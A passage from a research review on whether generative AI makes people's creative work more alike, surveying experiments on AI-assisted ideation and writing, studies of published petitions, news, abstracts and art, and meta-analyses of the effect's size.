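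Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people who saw only each other's ideas were settling on a common theme, much as people fixate on a single example, and that outside ideas partly undid this. Diversity was higher with AI ideas when the ideas from every chain in a condition were pooled. So if AI ideas also pulled separate chains towards the same suggestions, this effect was too weak to cancel the added variety within each chain.

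The researchers say AI made ideas "different, not better". Scores from a model trained on human ratings showed that the ideas were about equally original in all five conditions. So this experiment reversed the usual result for diversity but did not reproduce the usual gain for individuals.

### Seeing an AI idea and asking for one

Someone who asks a chatbot for an idea usually has nothing written yet and can submit the answer unchanged. Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study first saw several ideas from different sources, then had to add another. They knew they would learn how their creativity compared with that of other people and AI. Repeating an example would have defeated that purpose, so they may have treated the examples partly as ideas to avoid. Lee and Chung's toy designers had no such examples, so they could not have known that someone else had already come up with "Build-a-Breeze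 Castle".

The comparison group matters even more. In most of the experiments where assistants reduced diversity, the people without one worked alone. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw examples, and the people without AI saw the ideas of others who had seen similar ones. The results therefore can't rule out that AI ideas add variety to a group that is converging but still leave it less varied than the same number of people working separately.

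They also had no group that saw ideas from people outside the chain. Each AI example presumably replaced an earlier participant's idea, so people in the high-exposure conditions saw fewer ideas from their own chain. Six ideas from people in other chains might have increased diversity just as much. If so, the benefit comes from bringing in outside ideas, and a company whose brainstorming meetings keep producing similar ideas could get new ones from another department as well as from a chatbot.

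Among participants who rated their own creativity low, seeing more AI ideas made their answers more like AI ideas, but this effect was weaker when the ideas were labeled as AI-generated. Labels made no such difference among participants who rated their creativity high. Outside an experiment, AI ideas often circulate without a label, in a colleague's slides or a stranger's post, and readers may not know that many others have received the same suggestion.

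The chains leave out part of how ideas spread in practice. Each chain had only 20 people, all volunteers for a creativity test. The AI ideas came from one prompt to one 2023 model. Participants couldn't ask the model to develop an idea they liked. The model also never learned from what people wrote, whereas developers may train later models on text that people produced with earlier ones. An experiment more like an office or classroom would let people both consult an assistant and see each other's work, and would run long enough for people to encounter their own ideas again.

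## Experiments that change how the assistant is used

Using ChatGPT narrowed the range of toys people designed, but AI ideas widened the range of ideas in chains of people who were otherwise copying each other. The effect must depend on more than whether an assistant is present. Some experiments give people the same model but change what it does, or when, to find out which uses make people's ideas more alike.

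### Supplying the idea or explaining it

Dong and Yakura tested this with metaphors. In March 2026 they recruited 318 native and 326 non-native English speakers through Prolific. Each person described four experiences, such as the messiest room they had lived in, by completing the sentences "It feels like..." and "This is because...". One group worked alone. A second group received five complete metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation. A third group had to write their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it. Writers could use, change or ignore GPT-4o's suggestions.

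The researchers preregistered this comparison, which means they recorded their plan before collecting the data. The table shows the centroid similarity of the metaphors, without the explanations.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o supplied metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o explained the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

In the study's statistical model, similarity among native speakers rose by 0.036 when GPT-4o supplied metaphors (p < 0.001) and by 0.007 when it only explained them (p = 0.516). The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.013 to 0.027, so a modest rise is still possible. But the two AI conditions also differed clearly when compared directly (0.037, p < 0.001).

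This result is not very surprising, because people in the explanation group wrote their metaphors before GPT-4o could suggest anything. The main analysis covered only the metaphors, so the assistant had almost no chance to change what the researchers measured. The experiment does show that people's metaphors stayed varied even though they knew help with the explanation was coming, but the variety survived only in the metaphors, which they wrote themselves. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, similarity rose by 0.046 in the explanation group and by 0.028 in the group that received metaphors, and the difference between these increases could be chance (p = 0.12). They attribute the rise to a shared style of expression, though some of it may come from shared content, since an explanation can contain ideas of its own.

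Non-native speakers who worked alone produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did (p = 0.003). They kept this advantage when GPT-4o only explained their metaphors (p = 0.032), but not detectably when GPT-4o supplied the metaphors (p = 0.481). This doesn't establish that AI ideas erased the advantage, because the test of whether the gap had changed was not significant (p = 0.284). In the paper's appendix, the prompt for non-native speakers in the explanation group also tells GPT-4o to suggest metaphors. This is probably a copying error, since their metaphors stayed nearly as varied as those of people working alone, but if the software used that prompt, the group was not really thinking of its own ideas first.

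Non-native speakers with an assistant could use it in their first language and have their answers translated into English. Of 228 people, 84 did so. The average similarity of metaphors was 0.421 for this group, 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English, and 0.442 for native speakers. The plan listed this comparison as exploratory, and the researchers chose the test for a trend across the three groups afterwards. The trend was significant (p = 0.015), but it mostly reflects the gap between native and non-native speakers. The two non-native groups differed by only 0.006, and people chose the language themselves. Encouraging people to think in their first language would be easy, but an experiment that assigned the language at random would be a much better test of whether it helps.

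Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the writers with three models. They gave each model a persona for every participant, with that person's age, education, income, politics, first language and other details. They had not preregistered this part. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the pools of people who had received AI metaphors. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working alone. Having personas answer in their first languages narrowed the gap but did not close it. At a temperature of 2.0, GPT-4o mini's metaphors became more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

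Deng and colleagues' personas did better, perhaps because hobbies and careers give a model more detail than an income bracket does. The task may also matter, since people asked to describe a boring class can draw on one they sat through, and a list of demographic facts doesn't include that kind of experience.

### What individual writers gain

A writer has no direct reason to care how much a metaphor resembles other people's. To see what individuals gain from each way of working, Dong and Yakura asked 351 native English speakers to score the metaphors from 0 to 100, without telling them which ones involved AI. The table shows how the scores for each way of working differ from those of people working alone.

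| | Novelty and surprise | Fit and quality of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, GPT-4o supplied metaphors | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Native speakers, GPT-4o explained their own | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Non-native speakers, GPT-4o supplied metaphors | +0.8 (not significant) | +3.7 |
| Non-native speakers, GPT-4o explained their own | −0.2 (not significant) | +1.5 (not significant) |

Native speakers benefited from either kind of help, while non-native speakers clearly benefited only when GPT-4o supplied the metaphor. Dong and Yakura conclude that the workflow that helps individuals most also reduces the group's diversity most. But individuals may have little incentive to choose that workflow. Across all writers, people who received only explanations scored 1.3 points lower on novelty and surprise than people who received metaphors, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178).

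AI metaphors also helped weak work more than strong work. In an exploratory analysis, they raised native speakers' novelty scores by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 points near the top. Non-native speakers' novelty scores rose only in about the lowest fifth. The most inventive writers therefore have less reason to get their ideas from a model.

The incentive could be much stronger where software does the grading. Dong and Yakura had three LLMs judge the metaphors. Two of them strongly favoured metaphors from the group that received AI metaphors and marked down those from the explanation group, while the human raters did neither.

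### Thinking first, then consulting

Most chatbots don't separate an idea from its explanation, but anyone can think for a few minutes before opening one. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim, for example that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half could use it only after saving three ideas of their own.

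People who thought before using GPT-4 had ideas that overlapped less with its suggestions. The overlap, measured by shared vocabulary, was 0.65, compared with 0.90 for those who had GPT-4 from the start (p = 0.006). They also listed more ideas, 5.6 compared with 3.9, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). They took about 12 minutes instead of 10, and felt more strongly that the ideas were their own.

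Part of the result follows from the design, because nobody can copy a suggestion they haven't seen yet. Qin and colleagues measured variety within each person's list and found no significant difference (p = 0.189), but they didn't compare ideas between people. Less overlap with the assistant should make different people's ideas less alike, but it doesn't guarantee this, since everyone may think of the same first three arguments. The study also didn't include ratings of the arguments' quality.

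Earlier research on when to show people examples doesn't settle the question. Qin and colleagues cite one finding that early or repeated exposure improved creativity, and another, by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith, that seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming made ideas less diverse. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) compared 75 people who either worked alone or could request AI ideas whenever they liked. The combined output of person and model was better on every measure. But people with the model did no better than people without it when only their own ideas were counted, and they may have produced fewer. Reported mental load didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants chose when to ask, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing AI ideas early from the effect of seeing them at all.

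In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied timing by adding a person to a process that GPT-4 Turbo otherwise ran alone. Each short story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, either people or the model did every step. For others, people did only the planning, drafting, reviewing or revising, and the model did the rest. The experiment involved 333 people and 427 story versions.

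Stories from all-human chains had an average diversity of 0.53, and those from all-AI chains 0.19, where diversity is one minus the average similarity to other stories on the same prompt. When people had only one role, the diversity of the final stories depended on which it was:

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revised the story | 0.40 |
| Planned the story | 0.36 |
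| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed the story | 0.21 |

(The paper attaches the 0.40 to reviewing at one point, evidently by mistake.)

Drafts that people wrote and drafts that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from a person's plan were about equally varied at first, but the model's revisions removed nearly twice as much diversity from the human-written drafts as from its own. Li and colleagues suggest that the model keeps most of the plot elements in a human plan while changing how the story expresses them. A person who writes from an AI plan, by contrast, starts with a plot that resembles everybody else's.

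People revised last, so the model couldn't overwrite their changes, but their revisions may have lowered quality. Raters gave the revised stories an average of 4.5 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 5.3 for the stories that people only reviewed. But with about 24 chains in each arrangement, none of the differences in creativity between the four roles was significant. The researchers also recruited for each arrangement separately instead of randomly assigning people, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the differences in diversity are large, and reviewing, the role that helped diversity least, is what people do when they ask a chatbot for a complete draft and then comment on it.

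### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

Thinking first may not help if the assistant then takes over. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had 486 people in the UK find new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or sensors. In three groups, people first wrote down a short idea, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote it, offered suggestions or asked questions, depending on the group. A fourth group had an ordinary chat with GPT-4.1, and a fifth had no assistant. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas. Diversity here is one minus centroid similarity, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

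| | Quality | Diversity | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |

The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses about quality and diversity. Questions and rewriting both improved quality compared with no assistant. Ideas from the question group were much more varied than the rewritten ones (d = 0.76). The rewritten ideas were the least diverse, even though a person had come up with each one. Some of this similarity could be stylistic, since GPT-4.1 expanded ten words or fewer into a full description.

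It is less clear that asking questions is what protected variety, because the assistant in that group also gave people facts about the technology and an analogy from another field. One participant suggested using car cameras for video calls, learned from the assistant that the cameras work in low light and infrared, and changed the idea to a security system that detects threats. A search engine could have provided the fact that prompted this change.

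Ordinary chat is also a problem for the theory, because ideas were just as varied with it as with questions. It didn't improve quality either, so perhaps many people got little from it and mostly relied on their own ideas. Maier and colleagues suggest that some of the variety came from ideas that didn't follow the instructions.

In a second preregistered experiment, 640 people had to propose a product that students would buy for under £40. Questions from the assistant again improved quality, and again left more variety than having it rewrite an idea in one go (d = 0.39). But ordinary chat left more variety than questions did (d = 0.48). A new version of the rewriting assistant worked in steps and let people choose between its proposals. The ideas of people who used it were about as varied as those in the question group, and better than those of people without help. Suggestions preserved variety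 this time but didn't raise quality in either experiment.

Both experiments therefore support using questions rather than one-shot rewriting for someone who wants quality and variety. They don't show that questions produce more variety than an ordinary chat. The question group produced higher-quality ideas than people working alone but reported about as much mental effort. Exploratory results from the second experiment suggest that the extra effort compared with one-shot rewriting could be worthwhile. Students' average interest in buying the products was 2.51 for the question group's ideas, 2.34 for ideas from people without an assistant and 2.24 for one-shot rewrites, even though the rewrites had scored well for quality.

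### Several assistants, or one with many characters

Another approach is to change where the suggestions come from. Harsh Kumar, who led the earlier experiment that gave people either ideas or strategies, tested this with newer models in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026). Participants spent about five minutes on each of two essays. Some wrote alone, some had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and others had both models in different roles. For example, one model raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants gave short comments on the writing. The researchers recruited 419 people and, following preregistered rules, analysed the 247 who produced two usable essays.

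The average similarity between the essays' main points was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was small but significant (p = 0.033), which suggests that current models can cause some convergence even when they only comment. Using two assistants seems to have avoided this, but the direct comparison between one and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Only the pair had specialised roles, so any difference may not be due to the number of assistants alone. Giving each writer one assistant with a randomly chosen role might work equally well and be less distracting.

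Both arrangements improved the essays, by 0.33 points out of five with one assistant and 0.23 with two, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 scored the essays and agreed fairly well with human raters on a sample of 83. However, it was also one of the assistants, and Dong and Yakura's results show that LLM judges can favour AI-assisted work. People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often and found the help less useful. One wrote that the comments popping up from both models made them "less sure about my direction".

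In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with one main change. They had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten different characters, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, rather than sending GPT-4 the same request each time. They then gave writers plots drawn at random from the 300. Plots from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots produced by the original request.

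Their 97 writers worked alone, with one AI plot, or with up to five. Stories written with AI plots were no more alike than the others. Average centroid similarity was 90.6 for people working alone, 90.1 with one plot, and 90.2 with up to five. Although the study was small, its 95% confidence intervals exclude the increases that Doshi and Hauser found, 0.87 with one plot and 0.72 with up to five on the same scale. The intervals for the change from working alone run from roughly −1.4 to 0.4 with one plot and from −1.3 to 0.6 with up to five.

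Wan and Kalman also suggest that personas may make stories more varied than unaided ones, but the evidence is weak. An analysis of pairs of stories found this effect for writers with one plot (p = 0.019), but a more cautious analysis with one score per story found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.103). No group received plots from the ordinary request, so the evidence for personas depends on a comparison with an earlier study that used a different model. Nobody rated the stories, so it isn't known whether varied plots help individual writers as much as GPT-4's more uniform ones did.

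### Would people choose the better workflow?

All these experiments assigned people a way of working, so they can't show directly what people would choose, but the results on quality and effort give some indication. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, rewriting gave the highest quality for the least effort, so someone judged only on the quality of one idea has little reason to prefer the questions. The researchers looked closely at 20 conversations from the rewriting group, and in 18 of them the person accepted GPT-4.1's version without developing it further.

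People care about more than scores and speed. Participants felt more ownership of their ideas when GPT-4.1 asked them questions (5.7 out of 7) than when it rewrote their ideas (5.0). Most of Anderson and colleagues' participants also thought first before turning to ChatGPT, though nobody told them to. But they were trying to find ideas that nobody else would think of, which few assignments at school or work require.

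Habits of AI use can also spread through imitation. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who copy the AI habits of better performers. The habit of letting AI do most of the work became dominant, even though it slowed the group's progress in the long run. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how AI affects learning, but the human experiments are consistent with it when quality is the only reward.

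Most people therefore seem unlikely to choose the more varied workflow on their own, especially when they are in a hurry. Someone who sees everyone's ideas, such as a teacher or the manager of a design team, has more reason to require it, because they receive 30 versions of the same idea. Qin and colleagues' software enforced it by locking the assistant until people had saved three ideas, which added about two minutes. Personas would require even less effort from users, since a chatbot could automatically give each person a different one. They are the easiest of these remedies to introduce, but a company would first need to check that the ideas are still good.

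## Published writing and art since chatbots spread

If people mostly choose the easiest way of using an assistant, the effect should show up in what they publish. But published work is harder to interpret than an experiment. Writers rarely say whether they used AI, those who use it may differ from those who don't, and many things besides chatbots have changed since 2022. Some studies reduce these problems by using a comparison group that got the technology later or not at all.

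### Petitions on Change.org

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from 2 October, but Australians got it eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*.

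Suppose American petitions became more alike by 0.07 after the launch. Some of that rise could come from an election or a war that prompted many petitions. If Australian petitions became more alike by 0.01 over the same weeks, events common to both countries probably explain 0.01 of the American rise, and the other 0.06 is the estimated effect of the tool. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if petitions in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that directly, but Corpus and colleagues found that the countries had followed parallel trends before the tool arrived.

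Access to the tool raised the mean pairwise similarity of petitions by an estimated 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), which is 23% of the earlier average of 0.24. The tool appears to have written more than half of the petitions where it was available, according to a program trained to recognise its drafts. If the share were exactly half, a quarter of pairs would consist of two AI drafts. If only those pairs became more alike, their average similarity would have risen by about 0.22, nearly doubling.

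Other events could still have affected the result. The war between Israel and Hamas began five days after the launch and probably prompted many petitions on one subject, but this would distort the comparison only if it affected petitions in the other three countries more than in Australia. The estimated effect was about the same size every week, and the results held when the researchers added New Zealand and India to the comparison. A more serious concern is that the median petition grew by 54 words, or 49%, and longer texts can have more similar embeddings even if their subjects are just as varied. People still chose their own causes, so much of the extra similarity is probably in how petitions made their case.

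Raters thought the petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive on average, but the petitions didn't get more support on the site. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3). This matters because most evidence that AI improves individual work comes from raters' scores.

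Italy could provide a similar test in reverse, because ChatGPT was unavailable there for four weeks in spring 2023. If chatbots make writing more alike, Italian texts should have become more varied during the ban, relative to texts from neighbouring countries. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used the ban to study how many reviews people wrote, not how similar the reviews were. A study of similarity might not find much, because ChatGPT had been out for only four months when the ban began and some Italians used software to get round it.

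### Stories, local news and abstracts

ChatGPT reached most writers at the same time, so most studies can't make a comparison like the one with Australia. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, followed three kinds of writing from January 2018. They collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing and the abstracts of 80,238 computer-science preprints, both up to November 2024, and 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, up to November 2023.

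The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing, then calculated how much the scores varied each month. They tested whether this variance jumped when ChatGPT came out and whether its trend changed afterwards. They also used a detector called Binoculars to estimate the share of texts written by AI, and tested whether that share helped predict later variance.

| | Immediate change in variance | Trend after ChatGPT's release | Did the AI share predict variance? |
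|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | None detected | Turned downward | Yes |
| Local news | Large drop | Turned slightly downward (p = 0.049) | No |
| Preprint abstracts | None detected | Fell faster than before | Yes |

The fall in all three is suggestive, but each could have another explanation. Only the local news showed an immediate drop, and few reporters can have changed how they wrote within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The AI share didn't predict variance there either, so a change in what Patch published seems at least as likely an explanation. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT. The Reddit result could partly reflect noise, because the model predicts each month from the previous 20 and was fitted to only 83 months of data.

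Another problem is that the detector, Binoculars, flags text that a language model can easily predict. If people started writing more conventionally for some other reason, their writing might become less varied and Binoculars might flag more of it as AI, so lower variance and more flags could be correlated without any AI use. On benchmarks, Binoculars catches over 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags under 1% of human ones, but its accuracy on texts that people and models wrote together is less clear.

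In a more direct test, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source, in one case by half. It rose in another, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. The models' edits clearly caused these changes, but writers who use a chatbot may reject some of its edits.

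The rewritten texts kept nearly all of their meaning. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the new version had a similarity above 0.95. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewriting narrows style, but it gives no reason to think that the stories' plots or the papers' findings became more alike. Rewriting also removed some clues about the author, so programs that guess a writer's age group, gender or political affiliation from their text did worse on the new versions. For age, their accuracy score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from random guessing.

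Signs of scientists' native languages in their English writing were fading before chatbots spread. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a program could identify those languages from the writing. The program's performance fell most around 2016, when neural machine translation spread, and the further decline after LLMs arrived was not statistically significant. A researcher who compared only writing from 2015 and 2025 could therefore attribute to chatbots changes that translation software probably caused.

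### The same words in 34 languages

A third way to trace AI's influence is to follow the words that models overuse. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the reporters'. In the English endings, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times, while the reporters used it 16 times. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

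Juzek then checked how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in the news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%. A comparison set of words that the model and reporters had used about equally often became 4.5% less common. Results for individual languages ranged from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian.

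This method doesn't identify which articles involved AI. Reporters could have picked up the words from other people's writing, as participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment picked up words from a chatbot. The comparison words help rule out a general change in how the news collection was put together, but a change in its mix of sources may have affected some words more than others. Many of the overused words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, though the rise sped up after 2022. Juzek describes the findings as correlational.

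Even if chatbots caused the whole rise, news stories may not have become more alike. Twenty words make up a tiny part of a newspaper, and two reporters can use "emphasize" when writing about completely different things. Some of the words were so rare that their spread could make the overall vocabulary more varied. For example, "revolutionize" never appeared in the parts of the reporters' endings that Juzek compared. Juzek cites a 2025 study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more LLM-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

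Texts can also become more alike while each uses a more varied vocabulary, if everyone's vocabulary expands in the same direction. This happened with the petitions. With the AI tool, the variety of words within a typical petition rose by 6%. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in the titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most frequent. The same possibility makes it harder to interpret a finding that seems to contradict the trend. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that papers at a large computing conference have come to use a wider vocabulary, while shared four-word phrases have become about a tenth more common.

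### Artists who adopted image generators

Ideas and style can be separated more clearly in art, because researchers can compare what pictures show separately from how they look. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than four million works on a large art-sharing website. About 5,800 of the site's artists were known to have adopted image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which produce a picture from a written description. Zhou and Lee compared changes in these artists' work after adoption with changes in other artists' work over the same period.

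Adopters posted about 50% more works in the month they started using AI, and the increase doubled the month after before levelling off. By the sixth month, the share of views that led to someone marking a work as a favourite had risen from 2% to 3%. Zhou and Lee measured novelty by how far works were from one another, and got different results for subject matter and appearance:

| | Average novelty | Novelty of the most unusual works |
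|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Fell | Rose (marginally significant) |
| Visual style | Fell | Fell |

Typical subjects therefore became more alike even though the most unusual ones became more unusual. To see how this can happen, suppose an artist has made three works whose subjects lie at positions 0, 50 and 100 on a line. The average distance between pairs of works is 67. With an image generator, the artist quickly adds five more works at 50 and one at 120. The average distance falls to 35, although the artist has lost none of the earlier ideas and the range has grown from 100 to 120.

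Artists chose whether to adopt AI, which makes this weaker evidence than the petition study. A newly enthusiastic artist might post more, experiment with subjects and try an image generator at the same time. Zhou and Lee ran several checks for this and concluded that it didn't explain their results, but no check can rule out every difference between adopters and other artists.

### More works and a wider range

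Unusual works could become more common because AI helps artists find new ideas or because it lets them make more pictures. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tried to separate these explanations using data on 31,076 artists on an art website. They identified AI users from titles, tags and posts in communities reserved for AI art, then matched them with non-users who had been similarly productive and prominent before Midjourney came out.

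The researchers turned each work's subject into a text description and found the smallest shape in the embedding space that enclosed all of a group's subjects. Works at the corners of this shape count as frontier works, because removing one would shrink the shape. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, the AI users' shape grew faster than the non-users'. But when the researchers limited the AI users to as many works as the non-users, the AI users had on average about 2% fewer frontier works, compared with about 2% more at their actual output.

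Each AI-assisted work was less likely to contain something new, but there were enough extra works to widen the total range. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that working with AI made artists better at finding new subjects, but frontier works came from more people over time. Before AI, the most prolific tenth of the artists who later used it produced nearly 35% of that group's frontier works. By the end of 2023, this share had fallen to about 23%.

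A frontier can be wide even when most of the works inside it are alike. If a site had a thousand near-identical pictures of dragons and a few very odd pictures, its frontier would be wide, but most visitors would see only dragons. The measure also ignores quality, so a meaningless picture could expand the frontier as much as a brilliant one. Hidden AI use is less of a concern here, because the results held even if up to 30% of the supposed non-users had used AI, and counting AI users as non-users made the estimated effect look smaller.

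A market for stock images provides further evidence that total variety can grow. From December 2022, a large platform let artists sell AI images, but not in markets where the images would contain brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used those markets as the control group. The platform required artists to label AI images, so the researchers didn't need a detector. The number of new images per month rose by about 78%, and variety rose by 28% to 35%, depending on how they measured it. Variety would normally grow more slowly than output, because new images often resemble existing ones even without AI.

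These results come from pictures and may not apply to text. Artists who use an image generator usually still choose the subject, whereas a chatbot often supplies the idea itself. Most people also don't publish ten times as many petitions or stories because they have a chatbot. When output per person stays about the same, as when every student hands in one essay, there is no extra volume to make up for a fall in average distance.

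### Keeping a distinct style

The work of some artists and writers doesn't seem to have become more like everyone else's. Zhou and colleagues found that artists who had explored widely before adopting AI hardly increased their output afterwards, and suggest that these artists worked as deliberately as before and kept finding new subjects at the same rate. The researchers based this interpretation on group averages and didn't ask the artists how they worked.

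In the earlier study, adopters who moved towards more novel subjects tended to receive more favourites per view, whether or not their work had been original before. But artists who already had the most unusual visual styles tended to receive fewer if they made those styles even more unusual. Viewers therefore seem to reward unusual subjects more than unusual styles, which may be one reason why visual styles kept converging.

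Writers can avoid sounding like a chatbot once they know what to look for. Juzek cites evidence that the best-known AI words became less common after people began pointing them out, while lesser-known ones kept spreading. Some writers may have cut "delve" from their drafts, although newer models may also use it less. Avoiding a few well-known words still leaves the rest of a chatbot's style in place.

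Whether people who avoid AI offset the trend depends on how many there are and how they write. If half of all writers use an assistant and become more alike while the rest write as before, only a quarter of pairs are made up of two users, so average similarity still rises, but by less than if everyone used one. To cancel the rise, non-users would have to become less like each other by as much as users became more alike, assuming the similarity between users and non-users stays the same. None of these studies tested whether people who avoid AI are becoming less like each other.

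People with a distinct style may also stop publishing. On the stock-image platform, the number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by about 23%. Artists with and without AI both remained in markets for pictures of people, where sellers need legal permission to use a person's likeness, a requirement that may be hard to meet with AI images. In small, specialised markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

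## How large the effect is when studies are pooled

Experiments with AI assistants have found everything from near-total overlap between people's ideas to more variety than usual. A meta-analysis combines such results into an average. Researchers search for every study that meets their criteria, convert the results to a common scale such as d, and give more weight to the more precise ones. Many use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies. Each result gets a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is the variance due to the study's limited sample and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. When τ² is much larger than v, small studies count almost as much as large ones.

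### Two estimates of the loss of variety

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies published between 2022 and early 2026. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334. A positive number means that people using AI produced more similar work. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

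Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, that all the studies compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Some studies measured similarity with embeddings, and others had experts judge how varied the work was. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people solve a defined problem such as improving public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking (such as listing uses for a paperclip), writing, and visual art, which did not clearly differ from one another.

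This seems to contradict Terwiesch and colleagues, who suggested that the gap between models and people is widest on open-ended tasks. But their widest gap was for sustainable business proposals, which would count as idea generation here, and their narrowest was for listing uses for an object. Both results suggest that convergence is greatest when the task is a specific problem with many possible solutions. The number of answers may also matter, since divergent thinking tasks usually require a long list.

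De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small but significant loss of variety in essays and artworks published after AI tools spread. Both that result and their evidence of an effect that outlasts AI use come from only a few studies.

An earlier meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found a much larger loss of diversity. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but only four of the studies measured diversity. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size.

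| Comparison | Studies | Participants | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, compared with people | 21 | 4,582 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) |
| Creativity of people with AI, compared with people without it | 12 | 2,798 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) |
| Diversity of ideas with AI, compared with ideas without it | 4 | 1,017 | −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) |

The negative sign in the last row means less diversity, so the two meta-analyses found effects in the same direction. The four studies supplied six results, and dropping any one of them left the average between −0.66 and −0.95. But the results varied so much (τ² = 0.31) that the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular case. The usual formula gives a prediction interval of about −2.5 to 0.8 for the true effect in a new study of the same kind.

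### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference could be chance, since the weakest effect in Holzner and colleagues' interval is close to De Rooij and Biskjaer's average. The correction that turns d into g changes the result of a 100-person study by less than 1%, so it isn't the reason for the difference.

The two meta-analyses also included different kinds of study. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024), one of Holzner and colleagues' four diversity studies, had 59 people and 60 language models write short stories around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The models' stories were more alike: the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. Nobody in this study had an assistant, so it measured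 how varied models are, not how they affect their users. If it supplied only one of the six results, the average without it would still be at least 0.66 in size, so including it can't explain the whole difference between the meta-analyses.

The choice of measure could explain more, because the spread used to calculate d depends on what counts as one observation. Suppose an assistant raises the mean similarity of a pool by 0.05, and similarities between individual pairs of ideas have a standard deviation of 0.15. That gives d = 0.33. Averaging each idea's similarity to all the others first would partly even out unusual pairs, so the standard deviation might fall to 0.06, which gives d = 0.83. The same ideas could therefore produce a figure close to either meta-analysis's average.

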